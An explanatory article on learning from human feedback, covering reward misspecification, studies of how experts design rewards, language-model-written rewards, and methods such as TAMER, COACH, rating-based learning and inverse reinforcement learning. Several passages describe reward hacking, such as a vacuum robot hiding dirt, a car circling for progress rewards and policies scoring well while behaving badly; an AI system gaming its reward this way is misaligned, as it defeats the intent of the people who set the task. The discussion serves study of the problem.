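# Learning from human feedback when people cannot give numerical scores or demonstrations

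## What is the problem, and what kinds of feedback can people give instead?

Methods for learning from human feedback train a computer system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write as a formula. People judge what the system does, or show what they would have done, and a learning algorithm infers the goal from this feedback. Engineers have trained robots, game-playing programs and chatbots this way. The kind of feedback they ask for matters because a person may find one question about a task easy and another impossible.

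Hopper is a simulated robot with a single jointed leg that moves in two dimensions. Anyone watching clips of it trying to do a backflip can tell a good attempt from a bad one, but few people could say what makes a backflip good in terms of joint angles and speeds, and nobody can perform one with Hopper's body. The example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), where Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray called the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

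### How reinforcement learning works

The usual way to teach Hopper anything is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a stream of numbers. At each step the program reads off the robot's situation (its height, joint angles and speeds) and picks an action, which for Hopper means how hard to drive each of three motors. The rule it uses for picking is its *policy*. Let the policy run for a while and the result is a *trajectory*, a sequence of situations and actions. A short piece of a trajectory, such as a two-second clip, is a *segment*. A *reward function* attaches a number to every step, and the learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to make the total as large as possible. For a trajectory $\tau$ with situations $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, the total is

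$$G(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t).$$

Most tasks involve chance, so the algorithm maximises the average of $G$ over the trajectories the policy produces. Practitioners often multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

In a made-up example, each attempt lasts ten steps, and Hopper earns 1 point for every step in which its body rotates backwards and 3 points for landing upright. A clean backflip takes two steps to crouch, five to rotate and three to land and steady itself, so it earns 5 + 3 = 8. Toppling over and rolling backwards along the ground for all ten steps earns 10. The point values looked sensible when the designer chose them, but an algorithm that is good at maximising the total will produce a robot that rolls along the ground. Raising the landing bonus to 6 would put the flip ahead, 11 to 10, but the designer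 would first have to notice that something was wrong.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

Amodei, Christiano and Ray did in fact write a backflip reward by hand. It took them two hours, and it comes to this:

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1m + 0.05s)$$

Here $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the height of the body, $m$ measures how strongly the motors push the joints in the direction they are already turning, and $s$ is the speed of backward travel. The formula has no term for completing a turn or landing. Hopper did flip using this formula, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than a flip the robot had learned from under an hour of human judgements.

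Harder tasks go wrong in worse ways than two hours spent on a clumsy backflip. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) traced the trouble to four problems. One is *reward hacking*, where the learner collects the reward without doing the job. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner earns its reward once all the dirt has gone but observes dirt only through a camera, so it may learn to cover the dirt up. The rolling Hopper is another example. DeepMind (2020) located the fault in the description of the task and not in the algorithm. That seems right, because the algorithm maximised the numbers it received. A better algorithm therefore offers no protection and may well find the loophole sooner.

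If Hopper is rewarded only for a finished backflip, with 1 point for a full turn and an upright landing and nothing for anything else, it may never earn a reward, because it begins by twitching at random. Every attempt would then total zero, and the algorithm could not tell a promising attempt from a hopeless one. Designers therefore add small rewards for moves in the right direction, a practice known as *reward shaping*. These added rewards can change which behaviour earns the most total reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a common loophole in which a learner rewarded for progress goes round in circles, repeatedly collecting the same reward without reaching its destination.

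That bug has a known remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that some well-known failures of shaping come from hints that lack a certain form. In the safe form, the designer gives every situation a "potential", rewards the learner for any rise in potential and penalises it equally for any fall, so going round in a circle earns nothing overall. Few designers seem to use this form. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found shaping in 13. They examined eight of the 13 closely, and none explicitly separated its hints from its real goal. One of the eight penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves erratically.

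Numerical rewards are also hard to set for outcomes that should never happen. Wirth and colleagues give the example of cancer treatment, where the learner should avoid the patient's death at any cost. An infinite penalty would express this, but any policy with even a slight chance of a death would then have an average total reward of minus infinity, so careful and reckless policies would score the same. The designer therefore has to choose a finite penalty, and any finite penalty implies that some rate of deaths is acceptable.

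Suppose a designer assigns 100 to arriving, 0 to staying parked and −900 to a crash. Driving then scores higher on average than staying parked if more than nine in ten trips arrive safely. Knox and colleagues applied similar checks to nine published reward functions for driving. Seven gave a higher total to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to staying parked. Under all nine, driving could score higher than staying parked even with a worse crash rate than the researchers' rough estimate for legally drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where a low safety standard is more excusable than in the other eight.

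The last problem is trade-offs. Driving involves travel time, fuel, comfort, the law and other people's safety, and a reward function has to set how much each one counts relative to the others. The backflip formula has the same problem on a smaller scale, since nothing about backflips determines that height should have a weight of 0.3 and backward travel 0.05. Designers who do not know the right weights try several sets and keep the one whose behaviour looks best. They are then judging behaviour by eye and conveying their judgement indirectly, through the formula.

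### How experts write rewards in practice

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by this kind of trial and error. They then watched 30 people design reward functions. The participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour, and the ten best performers each received a ten-dollar bonus.

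In this small task, a simulated creature lived for 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the goal was for it to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It was hungry whenever it had not just eaten. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again. Participants had to choose only four numbers, one reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The obvious correct answer was a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, which matched the goal exactly and which every available algorithm could learn from.

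Nearly all the participants (97%) added hints anyway. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, the intended behaviour still earned the most reward under 83% of the final reward functions. When food and water were as far apart as possible, this was true of only 47%, so just over half of these experts had specified a different task from the one they meant.

Booth and colleagues had asked participants to think aloud, and the transcripts suggest a cause. Most participants (83%) judged how good each condition was by itself, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. One reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, so it should get 1, while hungry and thirsty was worst and should get −1. Thirst seemed worse than hunger, so hungry but not thirsty got 0.3 and fed but thirsty got −0.35. This is a reasonable ranking of conditions, but as a reward function it makes standing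 at the water and drinking forever the best policy, so the creature starves. Drinking gives about 0.3 a step. If food is nine steps from the water, a trip might bring ten steps of eating at 1, nine hungry and thirsty steps back at −1, and nine hungry steps out again at 0.3. That is 3.7 points over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step.

The second fault was harder for participants to notice. They tuned their reward functions to whatever learning algorithm and settings they happened to test them with. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over an earlier attempt that did far better with some standard algorithm. With one common algorithm, a participant's discarded version scored about 138,000 and the submitted version about 1,000. In a separate computer experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions for this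 task by how well the creature learned, then changed the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order.

An hour with a toy problem is a limited test, and a professional team would have more time and check its work. But real tasks rarely involve only four numbers and a correct answer that is easy to see.

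### Can a language model write the formula?

Another option, since 2023, is to have a language model write the reward function as computer code. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) did this by giving GPT-4 a one-sentence instruction and a description of the robot's simulated world. On Hopper's backflip, the resulting policy succeeded in 100 out of 100 runs, so it is no longer quite true that the backflip lacks a good formula.

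The researchers knew that it had succeeded because they watched the videos. They also had to watch in another task, where a four-legged robot was told to lie down. The instruction didn't specify which way up, and the person watching the first result replied that the torso should face the other way. GPT-4 then rewrote the code, and the next policy got it right. Writing the formula now took little effort, but someone still had to recognise the right behaviour.

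Later systems write even better rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), which compares such systems, reports that rewards written by language models now typically far surpass those written by people. These rewards still fail in familiar ways. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports on two of the systems, Eureka and URDP, across 20 tasks for robot hands. About 21% of Eureka's reward functions and 13% of URDP's gave no useful learning signal. Another 10% and 5%, respectively, gave the learner high reward even though it failed the task.

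Policies can also score well while behaving badly. Many of these systems keep whichever reward function leads to the best result on a benchmark, and that result is often measured with a hand-written reward. In the October 2026 comparison, nine of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid's walking and crawling tasks got at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the human raters, who were only two of the researchers, found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted a humanoid that hopped along facing backwards, and it scored about as well. A robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

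### Scores, demonstrations and comparisons

If people can recognise what they want, a system can try to learn directly from their judgements. People can express these judgements in three main forms, or *feedback channels*, and the backflip example shows how they differ.

With a *score*, the viewer watches one clip of Hopper and gives it a number, say 6 out of 10. This is easier than writing a reward function, because the viewer only has to judge one clip, without writing a rule that covers every possible behaviour. But people are not very good at deciding what a 6 means and keeping to that meaning an hour later, when Hopper has stopped twitching and started to flip.

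A *demonstration* is an example of the wanted behaviour, supplied by a person. The learner can copy it or use *inverse reinforcement learning* to try to infer the reward function that the demonstrator was pursuing. To demonstrate the backflip, the viewer would have to work Hopper's three motors by hand, fast enough to throw the leg into the air and catch it again. Filming a gymnast would not help much, because a gymnast has arms and a second leg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the research paper behind OpenAI's backflip, gives as a reason for looking beyond demonstrations that some robots have many joints and bodies quite unlike a person's.

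A *comparison* is easier to give than a score or a demonstration, because the viewer doesn't have to apply a scale consistently or perform the task. The viewer sees two short clips side by side and says which is closer to a backflip, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell. The 2017 team trained its backflip on about 900 such answers.

People cannot give feedback at every step, whatever kind they give. Hopper's policy practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours to learn the flip, while the human evaluator spent less than an hour giving feedback. Researchers who collect scores or comparisons therefore usually train a second program, a *reward model*, to predict how good a person would find a piece of behaviour, and use its predictions as scores the rest of the time. Those predictions can be no better than the human answers used to train the model.

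Several considerations affect which kind of feedback to use. Some people cannot give a particular kind for a particular task, as with demonstrations of the backflip. The kinds they can give differ in effort, which depends on how long each answer takes and how many answers the learner needs. They also differ in consistency, meaning whether the same person would give the same answer tomorrow and whether another person would agree. Finally, they differ in how much information each answer gives. "The left clip is better" leaves open whether it is slightly or vastly better, while a pair of scores would settle this if the scores had a stable meaning. More informative answers can be less consistent. Wirth and colleagues noted in 2017 that a ranking drawn from numerical ratings holds more information than a single comparison, but that it was not clear whether people could convey the extra information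 reliably.

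## Why is it hard for people to give numerical scores?

Someone who gives a clip of Hopper's backflip 6 out of 10 is using a scale that nobody has defined. Unlike a thermometer, it has no agreed zero or unit. A 0 might mean lying still or falling over, and the step from 6 to 7 might be larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3. Each rater has to decide these things alone, often without noticing, and then apply them consistently. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, list the usual results: some raters inflate their scores, others score sparingly, and a rater's bias can change over time.

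### Lenient and stern raters

Suppose two people rate clips A and B. The lenient one would give A a 4 and B a 5, and the stern one would give A a 2 and B a 3, so both prefer B. If the lenient rater sees only A and the stern rater sees only B, then A gets a 4 and B gets a 3. A reward model fitted to these two scores will learn that A is better, which neither rater believes.

The standard way to correct for differences in leniency is *centring*, which means subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores. Suppose one rater gives clip A a 4 and clip B a 5, while a stricter rater gives them a 2 and a 3. Their averages are 4.5 and 2.5, so after centring, both raters give A −0.5 and B +0.5. But if the first rater scores only A and the second scores only B, each score is also its rater's average, and both clips end up at zero. No other calculation could recover the raters' preference for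 B from those two scores alone, because two equally lenient raters who thought A was better could also have given the 4 and the 3.

Rating more clips helps only if the raters see similar batches. Suppose the lenient rater scores A among early clips, when Hopper mostly fell over, and gives that batch an average of 3, so A's centred score is +1. The stern rater scores B among much better late clips, which average 3.5 even on the stern scale, so B's centred score is −0.5. A again ranks above B, because centring has removed the real difference between early and late clips along with the difference between the raters. Assigning clips at random avoids this problem on average. Giving both raters a few of the same clips also avoids it, since their scores on those clips would reveal the two-point gap.

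A simple model shows how far such repairs can go. If clip $i$ has quality $q_i$, rater $r$ gives it the score

$$y_{ri} = a_r + b_r q_i + \text{error},$$

where $a_r$ is the rater's leniency and $b_r$ is how widely the rater spreads scores out. Centring deals with $a_r$, and dividing by the spread of each rater's scores deals with $b_r$. Both steps assume that the two numbers stay put. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, suspected that they do not, and that people raise their standards as a learner improves, though they did not test this. If Hopper gets one point better while the rater gets one point stricter, the scores stay flat and the improvement disappears from the data.

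### What psychologists found about judging one thing at a time

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the rater's task since the 1950s. A listener hears one tone from a set and has to identify it by number, with 1 for the lowest, 2 for the next, and so on. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) put the limit for tones at about 2.5 bits per judgement. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 2.5 bits is enough to identify $2^{2.5}$, or about six, tones without error. With a larger set, listeners make more mistakes and convey hardly any more information.

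*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviewed half a century of experiments in which people identified items from a set. For loudness, length, taste, smell and colour, people can tell two neighbouring items apart almost perfectly when those two are the whole set, but confuse them when they belong to a set of ten. Their mistakes therefore do not come from an inability to sense the difference. Long practice brings only small gains, and spacing the items further apart barely helps. In one experiment, listeners made much the same mistakes when the tones ran from 363 to 652 hertz as when they ran from 420 to 563.

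People's answers also depend on the items they judged just before. They judge an item to be closer to the previous one than it really is, and slightly further from the ones before that. If the same holds for backflips, a mediocre flip will score higher after a brilliant one than after a bad one. Stewart and colleagues knew of no experiment of this kind that lacked strong order effects, except where people made no mistakes. In one study, people had to guess without being shown any items, and their guesses still leaned towards the previous correct answer.

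Stewart and colleagues concluded that people have no lasting internal scale. In their model, a person judges how far the current item is from the last one and adds that difference to the last correct answer. Brown, Marley and Lacouture disputed this in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007). They accepted that the model predicts most of the classic results, including the effects of order, but objected that it does not predict how long people take to answer. They had also found that people become more accurate after a large jump between items, which the model did not seem to predict. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this improvement when fitted to the raw data, although it underestimates its size. Neither side denies the order effects, which matter more than this dispute to someone collecting scores.

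The tones in these experiments differ in only one respect, while clips of backflips differ in height, rotation and landing. Miller noted that people can take in more when items vary in several ways at once, so six is not a hard limit on the number of useful grades for a backflip. He also included the seven-point rating scale in a list of famous sevens, but suspected that the resemblance was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Rating backflips is harder in another respect, because there is no right answer to give raters as a reference point, as experimenters commonly give listeners after each tone. Using words instead of numbers does not fully solve the problem. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater found strong effects of order even when people only sorted items into categories.

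### Praise as a reward, and the dog that never goes home

People can also score a learner's behaviour as it happens, by pressing a button for praise or blame. The obvious approach is to treat the presses as rewards and maximise their total. Knox and Stone describe a program by Thomaz and Breazeal that did something close to this in a virtual kitchen, adding the trainer's signals to rewards from the environment.

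The trouble is that a trainer can praise every right step, scold every wrong one and still teach the wrong thing. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, illustrate this with Fido, a dog who should follow a path to the house and keep out of the garden. Suppose the owner gives 0.5 for each correct step, −0.5 for each step in the garden, and 1 for going through the door. The numbers for two routes might then be:

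| Route | Praise and blame | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps along the path, then through the door | 5 × 0.5 + 1 | 3.5, once |
| Three steps along the path, two through the garden, one back out to the start | 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 | 1 per lap |

After four laps Fido has 4 points, more than the trip home would have earned, and can keep going. Discounting later rewards does not fix this unless the discount is severe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, circling forever is worth about 17 and going straight home about 3.4. The loop stops yielding a net gain only if the scoldings cancel all the praise, which in this example means −1 for each garden step. The potential-based hints of Ng, Harada and Russell guarantee this cancellation, but ordinary praise does not.

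Ho and colleagues tested whether people really give feedback that adds up to a positive total around such loops. They asked 39 people to train 24 virtual dogs, each of which took a single step. Participants responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats, and the researchers coded the responses from −1 to +1. The responses along a six-step loop like Fido's added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Yet 92% of participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they had not assumed that dogs ignore such totals.

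In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog was scripted to improve, do the task perfectly on days six and seven, and walk the loop on day eight. By then, participants were praising correct steps less, though they hadn't stopped entirely. This reduced the problem but did not remove it, since the loop still earned +0.67 on average and 24 of the 37 participants gave it a positive total.

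The most likely explanation is that people use praise to tell the learner "that was right", and expect it to be understood that way, rather than as an incentive to repeat the action. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) let people train real learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward while others treated feedback as a message about the correct action. Across all their experiments, people strongly tended to use feedback as a message. Punishment seems to work the same way. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that gets the message across without hurting the offender to be as effective as one that hurts.

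### TAMER: predicting the trainer's approval

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), avoids Fido's loop by never adding praise up. It trains a model, $\hat H(s,a)$, of how much the trainer will approve of action $a$ in situation $s$, and repeats four steps:

1. Read any signal the trainer has given since the last step.
2. If there was one, compare it with the model's prediction and adjust the model to reduce the error. If there was none, change nothing, because the trainer may be looking away or may already be satisfied.
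3. Observe the new situation and predict the trainer's signal for every available action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction.

TAMER does not consider future rewards when choosing an action. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences when judging it, so the learner need not work them out again. Where the path runs past the garden, the model predicts +0.5 for staying on the path and −0.5 for leaving it, so Fido stays on the path. This relies on trainers judging each step by whether it leads to the goal, and many do not. In the first dog experiment, 17 of the 39 participants tended to praise any step on the path, even one away from the house. Feedback like that would give TAMER little basis for choosing to go forwards rather than back.

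Live feedback also arrives late. By the time a trainer presses the button, a fast-moving learner may have taken several more actions. Knox and Stone therefore spread each signal over recent steps according to the probability that the trainer meant each one. If $f(x)$ describes how likely a delay of $x$ seconds is, a step that began $t_i$ seconds ago and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds ago gets the share

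$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx.$$

In one task, a simulated car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and any feedback delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was assumed to be equally likely. If a press came exactly at the end of a step, that step would get no credit, the one before it would get 25%, and the two before that would get 37.5% each.

Human scores taught TAMER a decent policy quickly but did not take it to the highest level of performance. Nine people trained it to play the puzzle game Tetris. By the third game, it cleared about 66 lines a game, while the other learning methods in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared five at most. After hundreds or thousands of games, the best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines a game, but most of TAMER's trainers had stopped by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve it further. With the simulated car, agents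 trained by 19 people earned more total reward over 20 attempts, on average, than two versions of a standard algorithm, although the agents of the five worst trainers earned somewhat less than one of the versions.

### COACH: praise for getting better

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same score every time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) showed that people do not score this way. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green tiles. For two rounds, one group watched the dog walk straight across the green tiles, another watched it take a needlessly long detour, and a third watched it take the best route. In the third round, every dog took the long detour.

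On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of that detour an average of +9.8. Those who had already seen the detour twice gave it an average of −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8. The step was identical each time, but it was an improvement only on what the first group had seen, so there is no single fixed score for a model to learn.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that human feedback resembles a quantity called the *advantage*,

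$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then follows its present policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total it can expect if it follows $\pi$ from the start. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of +5 for a learner that always picks the worst action, but −5 for a learner that always picks the best. For the second learner, the best action has an advantage of zero. The formula therefore reproduces both the praise people give for improvement and the decline in praise once the learner has mastered a task.

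Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no model of the trainer. After each action, the trainer's feedback $f$ changes the policy's adjustable numbers $\theta$ directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for rare actions having fewer chances to receive feedback. For live use, COACH applies each signal to what the learner was doing a fraction of a second earlier, and keeps a fading record of previous actions so that one press can reinforce a sequence of them.

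The researchers tested both algorithms on a small wheeled robot that chose an action from camera images every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned. The researchers then constructed a case that shows why it forgot. The trainer rewarded the robot for staying still near a ball with many rapid presses, which TAMER added together into one large score. When the robot later stayed still again, correctly, the trainer pressed only once. That score was far lower than the model had predicted, so the model lowered its estimate for staying still, and the robot drove off even though the trainer had just rewarded it for staying.

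One of the researchers did the training and used praise in the way COACH expects, but other trainers may not. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH with three kinds of feedback: ordinary rewards, statements about whether an action matches the desired policy, and advantages. They found that COACH can settle on poor behaviour under all three, and proved that a modified version converges under each.

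### Grades instead of numbers

Another way to keep using scores is to make them less precise. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the rater one short clip at a time and asks for a grade from an ordered list, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The learner does not assume that the grades are equally far apart. It trains a reward model, adds up the predicted reward over each clip, and rescales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then works out where on this scale one grade ends and the next begins.

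It does this by counting. If a rater called five clips out of ten bad, three neutral and two good, the algorithm sorts the clips by predicted total and puts one boundary between the fifth and sixth and the other between the eighth and ninth. A sterner rater who called eight clips bad would simply push the boundaries up. Grade $i$, with boundaries $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$, then gets a probability proportional to

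$$e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})},$$

where $\tilde R$ is the clip's rescaled total and a larger $k$ means a more consistent rater. The value peaks halfway between the boundaries. With five equally wide grades and $k = 30$, a clip at 0.5 has a 62% chance of the middle grade and a 19% chance of each grade next to it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the rater's actual grades as probable as possible.

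The best number of grades seems to depend on the task. In a small test with one rater, one of the researchers trained a simulated running robot three times with each number of grades from two to eight, and three to seven grades worked better than two or eight. When a computer generated the grades in simulation, a walking robot did better with five or six grades and a four-legged one with two or three.

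White and colleagues also recruited 20 people with no experience of the simulated robots. Each spent half an hour giving one of two grades and half an hour giving comparisons. Policies trained on the grades performed about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better, and people gave 14 grades a minute against 8.7 comparisons. Six participants taught Hopper to do a backflip, and both methods succeeded. White and colleagues warn that tired or distracted raters may still grade inconsistently, but they did not measure how much this matters. Later work has varied the training method. For example, *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) treats each grade as both a category and a number, and learns how much weight to give each.

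### Using only the order of the grades

White's method has a side effect. Because each grade is most probable at its midpoint, training pulls all the "bad" clips towards the same predicted total, even if some are much worse than others. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, remove both the midpoints and the boundaries. Their method, R4, draws one trajectory from each grade, predicts the total reward of each, ranks the trajectories by those predictions, and compares the ranks with the grades:

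$$L = \frac{(p_1 - g_1)^2 + (p_2 - g_2)^2 + \dots + (p_n - g_n)^2}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of grades, $g_1$ is the first trajectory's grade and $p_1$ is its predicted rank, with the same notation for the other trajectories. Grades and ranks are both counted from 0. If three trajectories have grades 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. If the model ranked them correctly, the loss would be zero.

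R4 uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly as the predictions change. Ordinary ranks would be useless for training because they stay the same under small changes to the predictions and then jump, so they don't indicate how the algorithm should improve. For predicted totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

This loss uses only the order of the grades, so R4 keeps little of what makes a score numerical. Wirth and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that ordered grades can always be converted into comparisons, but comparisons alone cannot be converted back into grades. Using only the order also lets raters add a grade when they want a finer distinction, or merge grades they no longer need. Kharyal and colleagues included this feature because people's standards shift as they see better behaviour.

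They also proved that R4's loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that rank every higher-graded trajectory above every lower-graded one. The rater's own reward function is always among them, whereas it may not minimize White's loss. The proof assumes that the rater has a fixed reward function and never makes a grading mistake, which are strong assumptions given the experiments on tones. It shows that the method itself adds no distortion, but it doesn't show that the method can correct distorted grades.

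With computer-generated grades, R4 did better than White's method on all three tasks that used a fixed set of trajectories, either learning faster or reaching a higher final reward. Six further tasks, where grading continued during training, tested R4 against White's method and three methods that learn from comparisons. R4 learned faster than all four on three of these tasks and finished with higher reward on four tasks. But simulated raters don't get tired or change their minds, so the tests with people are more informative here.

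Eight people took part in those tests. Each gave 100 grades for a simulated robot arm, for Hopper or for both. They chose how many grade levels to use, from 4 to 12, and some people used a level only once. R4 learned faster and reached higher reward than White's method on both tasks, and did nearly as well with human grades as with simulated ones. Participants rated the overall workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also often gave different grades to trajectories that the task's built-in reward scored about the same. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people care about things the built-in reward leaves out, but inconsistent grading would produce much the same pattern. Each reward model learned from one person's grades, so the study did not test combining grades from lenient and stern raters.

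## When can people not demonstrate what they want?

With demonstrations, nobody has to decide what a score of 6 means, because the person performs the task and the learner learns from a record of it. But this requires that the person can perform the task and that the performance matches what they want, and each of these conditions fails fairly often.

### Copying the behaviour or inferring the goal

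A learner can use the record of a demonstration in two ways. The simpler one is *imitation*, which treats the person's action at each moment as the correct answer for that situation. A standard prediction program learns to predict these actions, and its predictions become the policy. The other way is to infer the person's reward function by inverse reinforcement learning and then train a policy on it.

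*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving to explain the appeal of the second approach. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but did not believe they could set the trade-offs in a reward function for driving. Replaying the steering movements from a recorded drive would not work either, because the traffic is different every time. A goal still applies when the traffic changes.

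Their method assumes that somebody has listed the relevant features of driving and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights $w$. If $\phi(s_t)$ stands for the features at step $t$, a policy's average total reward depends only on how much of each feature it produces:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big], \qquad \text{average total} = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

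Leave discounting aside and suppose that the expert's drives average two lane changes and 40 seconds of close following. If these are the only features, any policy with the same averages earns the same total as the expert, whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore aim to match the averages without ever finding out the weights. It does so in a loop:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and record its averages.
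2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is tiny, stop.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and that at least one policy in the collection then does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's real weights. They suggest that the designer look through the collection and pick one that behaves acceptably.

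### One demonstration, many possible goals

It is just as well that the method does not need the true reward function, because a demonstration cannot identify it. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), worked out which reward functions are consistent with a given policy, assuming that the demonstrator behaves optimally. Write $R$ for the list of rewards, one for each situation. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities that action $a$ leads from each situation to each other one, and $P_\pi$ the same table for the actions the demonstrator actually chose. Then $R$ fits the demonstrator's policy exactly when, for every action $a$,

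$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

$(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from each situation onwards. Multiplying it by $P_\pi$ gives the average of that total one step later if the demonstrator acts as usual, and multiplying it by $P_a$ gives the average after action $a$. The condition therefore requires that, in every situation, the demonstrator's usual action leads to an expected total reward at least as high as any other action would.

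If every reward is zero, every total is also zero. The condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any behaviour, so someone with no preferences could have driven exactly as the expert did.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate this case from two others. In the first, two sets of rewards differ only in their units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second matters more, because a demonstration can fit several goals that lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose Fido's owner demonstrates the walk home along a path that happens to be the shortest route. The owner may want Fido to stay out of the garden, or may only want him home quickly. If Fido learns the second goal, he will trample the flowers when a fallen tree blocks the path.

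More demonstrations of the same walk will not help, but a demonstration somewhere else might. If the owner takes the long way round where the garden offers a short cut, the second goal no longer fits. Amin and Singh proved that a learner free to choose any environment can determine the reward from demonstrations in a small number of them. The learner still cannot determine the reward's units or rule out that the demonstrator cares about nothing. This is harder with real robots. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, point out that people struggle to think up varied enough environments, and that building several physical ones may cost too much.

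Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a learner which only needs a good policy can use any reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Ng and Russell also suggested a rule of thumb: prefer, among the candidates, a reward function that makes the demonstrated policy look as much better than the others as possible. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, under which no policy is better than any other, but it isn't guaranteed to pick the goal the person had.

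### Robots that people cannot steer well

All of this assumes that the person can produce a good demonstration. Nobody can do that with Hopper, which has one leg and three motors. Many robot arms are not much easier to demonstrate with. A person usually has to steer the arm remotely, and Palan and colleagues note that the controls are imprecise and often have fewer independent movements than the arm. A joystick that moves in two directions cannot directly control an arm that moves in seven, so the operator has to switch between groups of joints, and the motion is less smooth than a human arm's.

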